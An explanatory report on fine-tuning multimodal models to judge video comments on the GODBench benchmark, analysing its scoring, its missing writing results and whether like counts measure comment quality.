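# Fine-tuning multimodal models to judge comment quality, and whether it improves the comments they write

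## Video comments, multimodal models and instruction tuning

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video frames as well as text and answers in text. Engineers can train one to judge comments on online videos, for instance by picking the best one or ranking several by quality. They can also ask the same model to write a comment. Training on judging exercises sharply raises judging scores. It is harder to test whether this training also improves the comments the model writes.

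Take one video from the Chinese platform Kuaishou. A man tries what he calls a polar buffet, which turns out to be snow with some blueberries. Here are three of the comments under it, in English translation:

- A: "Isn't it that he can't cook?"
- B: "Stomach: What is this thing I'm eating?"
- C: "Toilet at night: No, buddy, stop!"

B is the joke that Kuaishou marked as a GOD-level comment, a label the platform gives to heavily liked comments after its moderators have reviewed them. C did respectably, and A is the flat one. *GODBench* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from Kuaishou videos and their comments, uses the snow video to illustrate two kinds of task. In a judging (discriminative) task, the model sees the video and the comments and chooses among, ranks or labels them, for example by picking the best of the three. In a writing (generative) task, the model sees only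 the video and writes a fourth comment.

### How the model produces an answer

The model receives a video as a series of still frames selected by software. For Qwen2-VL, an open model, Lei and colleagues took one frame per second from videos shorter than 128 seconds, one every two seconds from longer videos of up to 768 seconds, and 384 evenly spaced frames from anything longer. Their average video lasts about 56 seconds, so a typical input has about 56 frames. An image encoder turns each frame into a series of vectors. The instruction and any supplied comments are split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and these become vectors of the same size. All the vectors then form one long sequence, most of it from the frames. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding audiovisual art, describes processing many frames efficiently as a central challenge for such models.

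From this sequence the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to more than 100,000 entries. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again for the next one. If x stands for everything supplied and y for the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

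P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model uses this mechanism both to judge comments and to write them. It needs only one token to pick the best of three comments. To write a comment, it must generate a dozen or more tokens in sequence, and each one narrows what can sensibly follow.

### What fine-tuning changes

Instruction tuning is further training of a model on examples that pair an instruction with the desired answer. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the given target answer, token by token. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as the sum, over all training pairs and all positions t in the target, of

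log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and training adjusts the model's weights to make this sum as large as possible.

Suppose the model gives the letters A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after being shown the snow video and the three comments. The target is B, so the loss, the negative logarithm of B's probability, is 1.20. One training step pushes B's score up in proportion to 0.7 (one minus its current probability) and pushes the scores of A and C down in proportion to 0.5 and 0.2. If many steps bring B's probability to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36.

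The stomach joke is part of x, the input, so its words are not among the terms of this sum. The exercise trains the model to produce the letter B when given the joke. A writing exercise would put the joke in y, and training would raise the probability of each of its words given the video.

The training target for a judging task can be longer than a single letter. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a multimodal model on 113,000 evaluation examples whose targets contain a verdict and a written reason for it, and they applied the loss to both. By contrast, GODBench's selection and ranking prompts explicitly forbid any explanation.

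Updating every weight in a model with billions of them takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. LoRA adds the product of two trainable matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is small. For an input vector x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x, though in practice a constant scales the second term. B starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as it did before until training changes it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with r = 8, there are 65,536 trainable numbers and 16.8 million fixed ones. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and found that an r of one or two could be enough.

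*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded what its small matrices could hold. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures. So even if LoRA matches full fine-tuning at judging comments, the task it was trained on, that doesn't guarantee it will match it at writing them.

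It would be a mistake to picture LoRA as bolting a separate judge onto an untouched writer. As long as the added matrices are in place, they act on every token the model produces, whether that token is a verdict or part of a joke. Training on letters therefore does shift the probabilities of the words in a comment. Nothing in the objective determines whether the shift is for the better. (The change is at least reversible: subtracting BA recovers the old weights exactly.)

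### The same video as four exercises

The snow video can be used for all the main exercise types. In the table, the three comments have the same letters as above, and the answer formats follow the GODBench prompts.

| Exercise | Instruction, in short | Comments supplied | Target answer | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choose the single best comment | A, B, C | B | 3 |
| Ranking | Order the comments from best to worst | A, B, C | [B, C, A] | 6 |
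| Classification | Put each comment in one of three grades | A, B, C | GOD-level Comment: [B]; High-Quality Comment: [C]; Ordinary Comment: [A] | 27 |
| Writing | Write a witty comment that could become GOD-level | none | "Stomach: What is this thing I'm eating?" | no fixed number |

The real exercises are often larger. Lei and colleagues describe each one by its number of GOD-level comments, which is always one, and its numbers of high-quality and ordinary comments. Selection exercises range from three comments, one of each grade, to one GOD-level comment among twelve high-quality ones. Ranking exercises use five comments and classification exercises use nine. Like counts determine the correct order in a ranking, although Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HotComment* that popularity depends on the platform and the audience as well as on the comment.

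Some of these exercises are harder than their short answers suggest. One ranking question concerns a film clip about a gangster's car. Two of its five comments are nearly identical. Both say that two shots to the body and one to the head would make even a supernatural being shake his head, but one names the gods and the other the King of Hell. The model has to rank the King of Hell version second and the other third, behind a line in which a gang boss complains that somebody has brought a god of death down on him over a car. The full target answer is "D, C, A, E, B". In a classification question, a studious-looking boy adjusts his glasses and then crushes a Rubik's cube in his hand. The GOD-level comment says he looked like a top student and turned out to be Thanos, which is a pun in Chinese because the words for both end in the same character. Choosing that comment may well require understanding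 the pun, but it may also take much less, since the other options include a remark about a stray cat and a bare "Are you serious?"

Even the longest of these judging targets carries little information. A choice among thirteen comments amounts to at most 3.7 bits, and an ordering of five comments to at most 6.9. A written comment is a string of tokens with a vast number of possible continuations at each step, and many different strings could be good. For example, the GOD-level comment under a video in which the superhero Ultraman Tiga faces Guan Yu, a general from the Three Kingdoms period, is a mock-classical couplet, but some other joke might have worked just as well. The table's "target answer" for writing is therefore a reference, one comment known to have worked, against which Lei and colleagues compare what a model produces.

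### Scoring the judging tasks

For selection, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the right comment. Guessing among three comments gives 33%, and guessing among thirteen gives 8%.

In classification, accuracy is the share of comments given the right grade, and exact match accuracy is the share of sets in which every grade is right. In ranking, an exact match requires the whole order to be right. Someone who calls all nine comments in a set ordinary gets five right (56%) but never gets a complete set right. Lei and colleagues' baseline, which always gives the most common answer, scored 59.25% on accuracy and 0.00% on exact match. Five comments have 120 possible orders, so a random ranking is exactly right about 0.83% of the time (they measured 0.87%).

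Exact match gives no partial credit, so a ranking that swaps the last two comments scores the same as one that reverses the whole list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines, does give partial credit and puts most weight on the top places. Each item has a gain, a number for how good it is. NDCG divides the gain of the item in place i by log₂(i + 1), so first place counts in full, second place counts 0.63 and third place 0.5. Adding these up gives the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing that by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG, so the best order scores 100%.

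Let the stomach joke have a gain of 2, the toilet joke 1 and the cooking remark 0. The ideal order, B, C, A, has a DCG of 2 + 0.63 + 0 = 2.63. These are all six orders:

| Order | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 2.63 | 100% |
| B, A, C | 2.50 | 95% |
| C, B, A | 2.26 | 86% |
| C, A, B | 2.00 | 76% |
| A, B, C | 1.76 | 67% |
| A, C, B | 1.63 | 62% |

The last row shows the worst possible order, with the flat remark first and the best joke last, and it still scores 62%. Shuffling the comments at random would average 81%. These scores are high because every order contains the same good comments, and even a comment in last place counts for half its gain.

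The problem gets worse as lists grow. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that, with the usual logarithmic discount, every ranking method's score approaches 100% as the number of items goes to infinity. They also proved that, on large enough datasets, NDCG still consistently scores the better of two substantially different methods higher. So NDCG is a reliable way to tell which of two models ranks better, given enough data, but a high score means little without a baseline.

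Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, propose building that baseline into the measure by using the expected score of a random order as the floor. They have in mind cases where an earlier filter has already removed the poor items, so any order scores well. A ranking exercise made up entirely of well-liked comments is such a case. A simple rescaling that sets chance at 0% and the ideal order at 100% lowers the score of the order C, B, A from 86% to 26%.

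The score for random rankings also depends on the gain assigned to each comment. On GODBench's five-comment rankings, random orders averaged 63.18%. With the standard discount, that average would be about 81% if the gains fell in even steps from 4 to 0, and about 59% if only the best comment had a gain. The benchmark's scores therefore seem to depend heavily on where a model places the top comment, and a model's improvement over chance is the amount by which its score exceeds 63%.

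### From judging to writing

These scores all concern the probability a model assigns to a verdict, given a video and some comments, whereas the quality of its writing depends on the probability it assigns to a comment, given only the video. Does a model that has learned to judge comments better also write better ones?

The answer matters for AI oversight because developers often train models to judge in the hope that the judgments will improve what models produce. Xiong and colleagues, for example, present their trained judge as groundwork for "scalable, superhuman alignment feedback", meaning feedback that could steer models toward what people want even where human judgment falls short. If judging scores can rise while the output stays the same, a developer who watches only those scores will overestimate how much the system has improved.

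## The GODBench experiment on judging video comments

In July 2025, Lei and colleagues published GODBench along with the best-known experiment on training models to judge comments. They fine-tuned two multimodal models on judging tasks alone, and both became far better at picking, ranking and grading comments. GODBench also includes a large test of comment writing that was run on many models, but Lei and colleagues published no writing scores for the two they had fine-tuned.

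### The videos and the comments

The researchers selected Kuaishou videos that had more than 10,000 likes, more than 2,000 comments and a GOD-level comment. This gave them 67,073 videos in 31 categories, the largest of which are comedy (19%), games (13%) and anime and comics (10%). They collected 1,577,201 comments from these videos, in three grades.

| Grade | Comments | Average per video | Average likes |
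|---|---|---|---|
| GOD-level | 80,357 | 1.2 | 49,882 |
| High-quality | 826,124 | 12.3 | 1,246 |
| Ordinary | 670,720 | 10.0 | 6 |

The GOD-level label comes from Kuaishou, but Lei and colleagues separated the other two grades themselves. They counted a comment as high-quality if it had relatively many likes or gained likes quickly for a while, and as ordinary if it had few. The average GOD-level comment has 40 times as many likes as the average high-quality one, which has almost 200 times as many as the average ordinary one. Ordinary comments should therefore be easy to spot, while telling high-quality comments from GOD-level ones should be harder.

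The experiment split the videos 10:1:1, with 55,894 for training, 5,589 for validation (checks during development) and 5,589 for testing. The test videos are therefore new to a fine-tuned model, but they come from the same platform and labelling process as the training videos.

Lei and colleagues label each judging question [1, m, n], meaning one GOD-level comment, m high-quality comments and n ordinary ones. Ranking questions are [1, 4, 0] and classification questions are [1, 3, 5]. The benchmark has 16,512 selection questions in three sizes, and 5,504 questions each for ranking and classification. It also has two sets of 6,725 generative questions. In one set, the model has to explain why a GOD-level comment works, and in the other it has to write a comment.

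### The fine-tuning recipe

The two models were Qwen2-VL, with about 7 billion parameters, and InternVL2.5, with about 8 billion, both open models from 2024. Lei and colleagues built training examples from the training videos and used only judging tasks: selection, ranking and classification. They trained with LoRA for one epoch (a single pass through the examples), with a batch size of 8 examples per weight update. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 5e-6. That is low for LoRA, where around 1e-4 is more common.

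The GODBench paper leaves out the number of training examples and the rank r of the LoRA matrices, both of which anybody repeating the experiment would need. One question of each kind and size for every training video would make about 280,000 examples and 35,000 updates, but the real number of examples could be much smaller.

The training recipe includes no writing exercises. It uses the same kinds of question as the test. If the training targets also had the same form as the test answers, each was a letter, an ordered list of letters, or letters sorted under three headings.

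### The judging results

The table gives the main results in percent. The chance column is the average of five rounds of random answers, and the last column comes from ten human volunteers.

| Task | Chance | Qwen2-VL before | Qwen2-VL after | InternVL2.5 before | InternVL2.5 after | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection [1, 1, 1] | 33.40 | 45.75 | 66.24 | 44.27 | 70.27 | 84.21 |
| Selection [1, 3, 0] | 24.65 | 30.24 | 50.32 | 28.61 | 54.63 | 70.59 |
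| Selection [1, 12, 0] | 7.88 | 13.33 | 30.41 | 13.19 | 33.57 | 42.86 |
| Ranking, NDCG | 63.18 | 62.98 | 71.45 | 45.43 | 74.81 | 79.01 |
| Ranking, exact match | 0.87 | 0.77 | 3.07 | 0.52 | 4.96 | 10.53 |
| Classification, accuracy | 46.22 | 38.37 | 64.37 | 43.41 | 69.53 | 70.37 |
| Classification, exact match | 0.37 | 0.09 | 8.13 | 0.20 | 10.12 | 11.11 |

(The original results list InternVL2.5 as 8B before fine-tuning and 7B after. Elsewhere the unmodified model also appears as 7B, so this is probably one model under two labels.)

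When choosing among three comments, Qwen2-VL gained 20 points and InternVL2.5 gained 26. Among thirteen, both models went from about 13% to roughly four times the chance rate. Both also overtook GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, on every measure. GPT-4o got 54.19% of the three-way questions right and 18.84% of the thirteen-way ones. With about 5,500 questions of each kind, the standard error is around 0.6 of a point, so random variation in the test questions can't explain gains this large.

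In three-way selection, the models improved mostly by learning to tell a GOD-level comment from a merely well-liked one, which is the harder distinction. Lei and colleagues also recorded how often a model picked either of the two better comments rather than the ordinary one. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL did so 84.06% of the time, but it picked the GOD-level comment only 45.75% of the time. So when it avoided the ordinary comment, it chose the GOD-level one in 54% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning raised that share to 73%. For InternVL2.5 the share rose from 54% to 77%, and for the volunteers it was 88%.

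The human scores are an unreliable basis for comparison. Lei and colleagues don't say how many questions the volunteers answered, but six of the seven human percentages in the table and its text that are plain proportions match fractions with small denominators: 16/19, 12/17, 3/7, 2/19, 19/27 and 1/9. This suggests that the volunteers answered few questions of each kind. If 84.21% is 16 right answers out of 19, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 97%, and the fine-tuned InternVL2.5's score falls inside it. The ranking questions may also have been easier for the volunteers, since Lei and colleagues describe them as [1, 4, 0] in the text but as [1, 2, 2] in the caption of a screenshot. It's fair to say that people did better than the fine-tuned models at selection, but it's unclear how much better.

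### How much of the gain is better judgment

Much of InternVL2.5's 29-point ranking gain, the most impressive-looking in the table, may have nothing to do with judging comments. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 45.43% on NDCG, far below the 63.18% for random orders. Even a model that always gives the same order should score about 63%. To score far below that with valid answers, InternVL2.5 would have to prefer the worse comments. Its selection scores were above chance, so it apparently didn't prefer them, which suggests that some of its ranking answers were invalid.

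InternVL2.5's below-chance score more likely came from answers that weren't valid rankings, such as lists with letters missing or repeated. If these scored zero and the valid answers were no better than random, an invalid share of 28% would produce exactly that score. Training on many correctly formatted lists would fix this even if it taught the model nothing about jokes. On this reading, 17.8 of the 29.4 points only bring InternVL2.5 up to chance, and the other 11.6 reflect better ranking. Qwen2-VL started at chance, so nearly all of its 8.5-point gain reflects better ranking. The volunteers scored 15.8 points above chance.

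In classification, a model can score 59.25% without judging anything, by calling every comment ordinary. (Full sets of nine would give 56%, so some sets probably had fewer high-quality comments than planned.) Neither model came near that score before fine-tuning, and GPT-4o didn't reach it. Of the 26 points that Qwen2-VL gained, 21 could have come from learning how common each grade is. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL does only 5 points better than always answering "ordinary" and InternVL2.5 does 10 points better, though the volunteers do only 11 points better.

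Exact match is the better guide here because the constant answer scores zero on it. Qwen2-VL went from 0.09% to 8.13% and InternVL2.5 from 0.20% to 10.12%, while random answers get 0.37%. Knowing how common each grade is doesn't get a model to 8%, so both must have learned something about individual comments.

The published figures also contain a discrepancy. Annotators sorted the GOD-level comments in the test into five categories by technique: rhetorical techniques such as puns, divergent associations (for example, imagining something that isn't in the video or speaking as somebody else), clever writing, memes and cultural references, and emotional resonance. In an appendix that gives each model's score by category, the fine-tuned models' classification scores are higher in all five categories than overall. Qwen2-VL scores between 69.19% and 73.00% in the five categories but 64.37% overall,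 and InternVL2.5 scores between 74.53% and 76.99% but 69.53% overall.

An average normally can't be lower than all of the scores that go into it. The next table shows the average of the five scores, weighted by the share of comments under each heading, beside the overall score that Lei and colleagues report.

| Task | Qwen2-VL, from the parts | Qwen2-VL, reported | InternVL2.5, from the parts | InternVL2.5, reported |
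|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection [1, 1, 1] | 71.3 | 66.24 | 74.9 | 70.27 |
| Selection [1, 3, 0] | 54.9 | 50.32 | 58.9 | 54.63 |
| Selection [1, 12, 0] | 30.5 | 30.41 | 34.0 | 33.57 |
| Ranking, NDCG | 74.9 | 71.45 | 77.3 | 74.81 |
| Classification, accuracy | 71.2 | 64.37 | 75.8 | 69.53 |

For the same two models before fine-tuning, this calculation comes within 0.7 points of the reported score on all five tasks. After fine-tuning, it is close only for thirteen-way selection and is 2.5 to 6.8 points too high on the other four. Questions without a heading, or comments filed under several, are unlikely to explain the gap, because the benchmark has 6,706 technique labels for 6,725 GOD-level comments. Lei and colleagues give no reason for it, but the two sets of scores may come from different training runs or different versions of the test.

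Both sets of figures show that fine-tuning raised judging scores considerably, but the discrepancy between them makes the size of the rise uncertain by several points. It also leaves unclear whether InternVL2.5 is just below the human volunteers at classification or about 5 points above them.

The gains were also uneven in thirteen-way selection, where the figures agree. Qwen2-VL improved by 22.5 points on divergent associations but only 5.6 on emotional comments, while InternVL2.5 improved by 24.7 and 10.0. More than a third of labelled comments belong to one type of divergent association, in which the commenter takes on another role. If these comments tend to share a recognisable wording, the models may partly have learned to spot a popular format. GOD-level comments also tend to be shorter than high-quality ones. Lei and colleagues report no run with the video removed, so it's hard to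 know how much the models' choices depended on it.

### The missing writing scores

None of the results on the generative tasks include the fine-tuned models. The main table of writing results has 17 rows, each for a model with or without a particular prompting method. A second table shows the effect of giving a model five GOD-level comments from similar videos before it writes. In a user study, people voted for the most creative comment among those written by five versions of the same base model: the plain model, one given five examples, two with different kinds of step-by-step prompting, and one with Ripple of Thought, a longer prompting method that Lei and colleagues introduce alongside the benchmark.

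The GODBench experiment fine-tuned Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 to judge comments. When GPT-4o rated the quality of comments written by the unmodified models, Qwen2-VL scored 332.65 and InternVL2.5 scored 342.23. The study doesn't report these scores for the fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether training on judging changed the quality of their comments.

Testing the fine-tuned models on writing would have taken little extra work, because the writing questions, the GPT-4o judge and the human raters were already in place. Lei and colleagues also provide a reduced version of the benchmark, a fifth of the full size, for people with limited computing power. Their writing experiments compare ways of prompting, and the fine-tuned models appear only in the part on judging, so the omission probably reflects what they were interested in. Their results neither show nor refute that fine-tuning a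 model to judge comments improves the ones it writes.

The GODBench paper makes one claim that goes beyond judging scores. It says the improvement indicates that GODBench "effectively enhances [the models'] conceptual understanding of Comment Art", its name for creative commenting. This claim rests only on the selection, ranking and classification results, and appears in the paper's answer to whether models can tell artistic comments from ordinary ones.

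GODBench also tests conceptual understanding separately, through an explanation task in which a model must name the techniques behind a GOD-level comment and explain why it works. The unmodified models did badly at naming the techniques. Averaged across the five headings, Qwen2-VL scored 20.3%, InternVL2.5 22.2% and GPT-4o 29.7%. If fine-tuning had deepened the models' understanding, these scores should show it, but Lei and colleagues don't report them for the fine-tuned versions.

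A model that picks the right multiple-choice answer may well be unable to explain the joke. In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that multiple-choice and classification formats understate how hard it is to interpret a funny or ironic video, and that understanding is more about explaining how the humour comes about than assigning a label. They asked models to explain the implied meaning of 1,000 social media videos. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, gave an explanation that matched the human annotation 61% of the time, against 99.7% for a human baseline.

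Even a good explanation wouldn't show whether the model can write good comments. Lei and colleagues say that generative tasks measure this ability more accurately than judging tasks do.

### Later work

The models in this experiment are now two years old, and much stronger ones exist. Nobody appears to have published newer scores on GODBench or tested the fine-tuned models on writing comments. The project page from Lei and colleagues lists only the original results, and Wang and colleagues mention GODBench only as related work. Newer models might already be better at telling GOD-level comments from well-liked ones, so fine-tuning them may not produce the gains of 20 points and more seen here.

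The closest thing to a follow-up is HotComment, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues that covers comments from several Chinese platforms. They had newer models, including Qwen3-VL and a version of Gemini 2.5, write comments on videos. But they didn't fine-tune the open models further, so their results can't show how training a model to judge comments affects the comments it writes.

For each platform, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to predict whether a comment will be popular, and they report an accuracy of 82.61%. The classifier is a small separate model based on BERT, an older kind of language model. It reads text and returns only a score, so it can't write comments. Wu and colleagues also tested comment writing, but they trained no model that can write. Lei and colleagues did train such models, but published only their judging scores.

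### The argument from better judging to better writing

Without a direct test, anybody who expects the fine-tuned models to write better comments needs an argument. It would start from the rise in judging scores and rely on four premises:

1. The judging score tracks quality, so a model that scores higher has become better at telling good comments from bad ones.
2. The model uses what it learned from judging when it writes.
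3. The training does not damage the model's writing.
4. The measure of writing would show a change.

If the first three premises are true, the model's comments should get better. The last must also be true for a score to show the improvement. A false premise would remove this reason to expect better comments, but they might still improve for some other reason.

GODBench partly supports the idea that the judging score tracks quality. The selection gains are large, and the exact-match gains in classification are hard to get without some sense of which comments are better. But "better" here means better liked on Kuaishou. A model that learned to predict likes from superficial features would earn the same score as one that learned what makes a joke good.

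The experiment doesn't show whether a model uses this knowledge when it writes. *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research on humour, metaphor, sarcasm and similar uses of language, argues that understanding such language and producing it both depend on perception, knowledge and reasoning, so training one might help the other. But it adds that producing such language also takes creativity. Even if a model reliably recognises "Stomach: What is this thing I'm eating?" as the best comment under the snow video, to write it the model would still have to come up with the idea of giving the stomach a voice.

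The low learning rate and single epoch make severe damage to the models' writing less likely. But the models apparently trained only on answer letters and lists, with no written comments among the targets to help preserve their writing ability. A model trained this way could become terse or dull when asked for a joke, even as it gets better at judging comments.

The GODBench scores might miss a change in comment quality, or show one that isn't there. GPT-4o rated comments from step-by-step prompting above comments from a model that had seen five examples, but the human voters ranked them the other way around.

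## Whether like counts measure comment quality

The argument that better judging leads to better writing assumes that a model with a higher judging score has become better at recognising good comments. On GODBench, that assumption depends on an answer key derived mostly from likes. The instruction in the ranking prompt is to order comments by quality, but the correct answer is their order by like count.

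### What goes into a like count

The number of likes on a comment is the number of people who saw it multiplied by the share of them who liked it. If 100,000 people see a comment and 1% of them like it, it gets 1,000 likes. If 5,000 people see another and 10% like it, it gets only 500, although each reader was ten times as likely to like it. GODBench provides like counts but no view counts, so its answer key would wrongly rank the first comment above the second.

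A like-based label might reflect four things: the comment's wit, or craft (how well it is made); its popularity (how much a particular audience likes it); its constructiveness (how much it adds to a discussion); and its exposure (how many people see it, which is partly luck). A comment can be high on any one of these and low on another.

Like counts are a less reliable measure of wit when readers upvote their own political side. Risch and Krestel (2020), in *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, studied 61 million comments on the website of the Guardian, a British newspaper. Readers tended to upvote comments about the Labour party more than comments about the Tories. In a survey after the 2017 election, 73% of the site's readers said they had voted Labour and 8% Tory. Equally sharp jokes about the two parties would probably get different numbers of upvotes.

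A comment's popularity can also be a poor guide to how constructive it is. One Guardian comment, a jibe that Brexit supporters were turning Britain into a second-rate country, got 2,615 upvotes and three replies. Another, which asked why some people were so strongly against gay marriage, got 82 upvotes but did more to start a discussion, with 20 replies. Wit and constructiveness can differ too. A warning under the snow video that city snow can contain pollutants would be useful without being funny, while the stomach joke is funny but has no practical use.

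Exposure can vary independently of all three. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) compares articles on Hacker News, a link-sharing site, that had exactly three upvotes when they entered the ranking, within half an hour of submission. Those that first appeared on the front page averaged 57 more upvotes than the others, after controlling for time and day. An article's starting position depended on what else was in the ranking at that moment, so much of this popularity was luck. In mental-health forums, *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that the earliest replies got the most upvotes despite being of lower quality. Their advantage was larger than it would have been if voters had arrived evenly over time and voted at random among the replies already posted.

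In GODBench's ranking question about the gangster's car, two nearly identical jokes rank second and third. Their order may reflect exposure rather than wit. The King of Hell may make a slightly better punchline than the gods, but that joke could also have ranked higher if it had been posted an hour earlier.

An early lead also tends to grow. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a site's design affects this in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy format in which people give funny answers to a prompt. On the site Bokete, users can see other people's answers and vote counts while they vote, so early answers have a head start and popular ones attract more votes. Another site, Oogiri-Chaya, hides the answers until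 submissions close and the vote counts during voting.

Besides showing vote counts, Kuaishou displays the comments it has marked as GOD-level, so some of their large lead in likes may have come after moderators applied the label.

### Cues a model could use instead

Luck isn't visible in a comment's text, so it mostly just limits how high a model can score. The bigger worry is features of the text that tend to go with likes, of which length is the easiest to measure. Lei and colleagues report average lengths of 21.0 for GOD-level comments, 29.7 for high-quality ones and 16.3 for ordinary ones, probably in Chinese characters.

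In the four-way and thirteen-way selection questions, every wrong option is a high-quality comment, so a model could beat chance by choosing the shortest. How well this works depends on how much lengths vary within each grade, which Lei and colleagues don't report. If they followed an exponential distribution, where most comments are short and a few are very long, the shortest of four would be the GOD-level one with probability

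(1/21.0) ÷ (1/21.0 + 3/29.7) = 0.32

compared with 0.25 for a guess. Among thirteen comments the same rule would be right 10.5% of the time instead of 7.7%. It would do better still if lengths varied less. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL got 30% of the four-way questions right, so a rule that reads nothing might have beaten it. Fine-tuning took it to 50%, which length alone probably doesn't explain.

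When the options include ordinary comments, the GOD-level comment tends to be of medium length. Choosing a medium-length comment is a slightly more complicated rule, but a network with billions of parameters could easily learn it.

A model could also use format to identify GOD-level comments. The stomach and toilet jokes under the snow video both begin with the name of a thing and a colon. If many GOD-level comments do the same, a model can score better by detecting the colon, whether or not the joke is good.

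These cues are somewhat relevant to quality. Lei and colleagues count conciseness among the techniques of good commenting, and shortening a joke often improves it. But brevity is a small part of why the stomach joke is funny. A model that had learned to prefer short comments would get credit on the test even if it had learned almost nothing about how to write a good one.

### Controls that would expose the cues

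GODBench's random and most-common-answer baselines wouldn't reveal a model that relies on length or format, but other controls could.

One is to remove the video. Researchers would fine-tune and test the same model on the same questions with the comments alone. If it then got 45% of the four-way questions right, against 50% with the video, only five points of its accuracy would depend on seeing what the comments are about. A real judge of wit should lose much more than that. Sakabe and colleagues took top-voted Oogiri answers and attached them to unrelated prompts, and their average funniness rating was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 4. Top-voted answers to the right prompts averaged 2.56. (A good text-only score wouldn't be proof of cheating, however. From three comments about eating something strange, a model can guess a fair amount about the video.)

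A length-only rule is even easier to test. Researchers would use the training videos to estimate how likely a comment of each length is to be GOD-level, then choose the most likely option in each test question. The rule's accuracy would be a fairer baseline than chance for measuring what a model has learned.

The most demanding control is to use wrong options that are within two or three characters of the GOD-level comment's length and were posted at about the same time. A fine-tuned model that kept most of its accuracy on these questions would have to be using something other than length or earlier posting, and wit would be a more plausible candidate.

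If matching leaves too little data, researchers can adjust for position instead. Risch and Krestel kept only the first ten comments under each article and calculated each comment's share of the ten comments' upvotes. They compared that share with the average for comments in the same position under other articles. A third comment with 20% of the upvotes counts as a top comment only if third comments average less than that.

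Even after this adjustment, the most upvoted Guardian comments averaged 76 words and the least upvoted 44, so correcting for position doesn't remove length as a cue. On Kuaishou, by contrast, the shorter kind does better when GOD-level comments are compared with high-quality ones. A model that learned to use length on one site could therefore judge comments on the other less accurately than if it ignored length.

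### HotComment and the audience

HotComment, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in April 2026, makes this dependence on the site explicit. It defines popularity as

π(c | x, p, a)

where c is the comment, x the content it responds to, p the platform and a the audience. The same comment can therefore be popular on Bilibili, a video site, and ignored under a story on Tencent News. In these terms, GODBench covers a single platform and whichever audience happened to be watching.

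Wu and colleagues collected about 1.4 million content-comment pairs from 34,000 videos and more than 43,000 articles. They count a comment as popular if it is among the 15 most liked on its video or article and has either more than 10% of the top comment's likes or more than 2,000 likes. They count a comment as unpopular if it was posted on the same day as the content and has ten likes or fewer. They take at most ten unpopular comments per item.

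The same-day condition is a sensible but partial control for exposure, because it excludes comments that got few likes only because they were posted late. But a few hours can still matter a lot, and the popular comments have no matching condition. The two definitions also overlap as written, since a same-day comment with eight likes can satisfy both if the top comment has 60.

HotComment scores the comments that models write in three ways:

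- **Content quality** combines similarity to popular human comments on the same item, with more weight on the most liked, and a style rating. GPT-4o and another language model, Qwen3-14B, rate the style on linguistic expression, creative imagination, emotional resonance, and social and cultural influence.
- **Popularity prediction** is the output of a classifier trained on likes from the platform.
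- **User behaviour simulation** uses Qwen3-14B to estimate how an audience would react. The simulated audience is a mixture of interested and casual viewers, with user groups drawn from statistics about each platform.

These are some of the results for comments on videos.

| Model | Style rating | Predicted popularity | Simulated engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.63 | 72.05 | 73.09 |
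| GPT-4o | 55.71 | 72.06 | 73.01 |
| Mistral 3.1 (24B) | 54.25 | 74.22 | 76.08 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 49.81 | 72.52 | 70.58 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) with StyleCmt | 60.98 | 82.06 | 84.09 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 49.43 | 62.03 | 65.08 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision with StyleCmt | 57.42 | 75.07 | 75.04 |

Wu and colleagues propose StyleCmt, a method for writing comments. It retrieves popular comments on similar content, identifies the dominant styles, has the model write several candidates in those styles and keeps the one that fits best. It raised every score for every model they tested. This is partly to be expected, because the method imitates popular comments and much of the benchmark rewards resemblance to them. None of the scores in the main results comes from people reading the comments.

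Style ratings and predicted likes can also rank models in opposite orders. When models wrote comments on articles, Llama 3.1 (8B) got a style rating of 47.66 and Qwen2.5 (0.5B) got 31.34, but the classifier gave Qwen2.5 a popularity score of 66.69 and Llama 47.25. Perhaps dull comments really are popular on these platforms, or perhaps the classifier misjudges machine-written comments.

### Learning the taste of New Yorker readers

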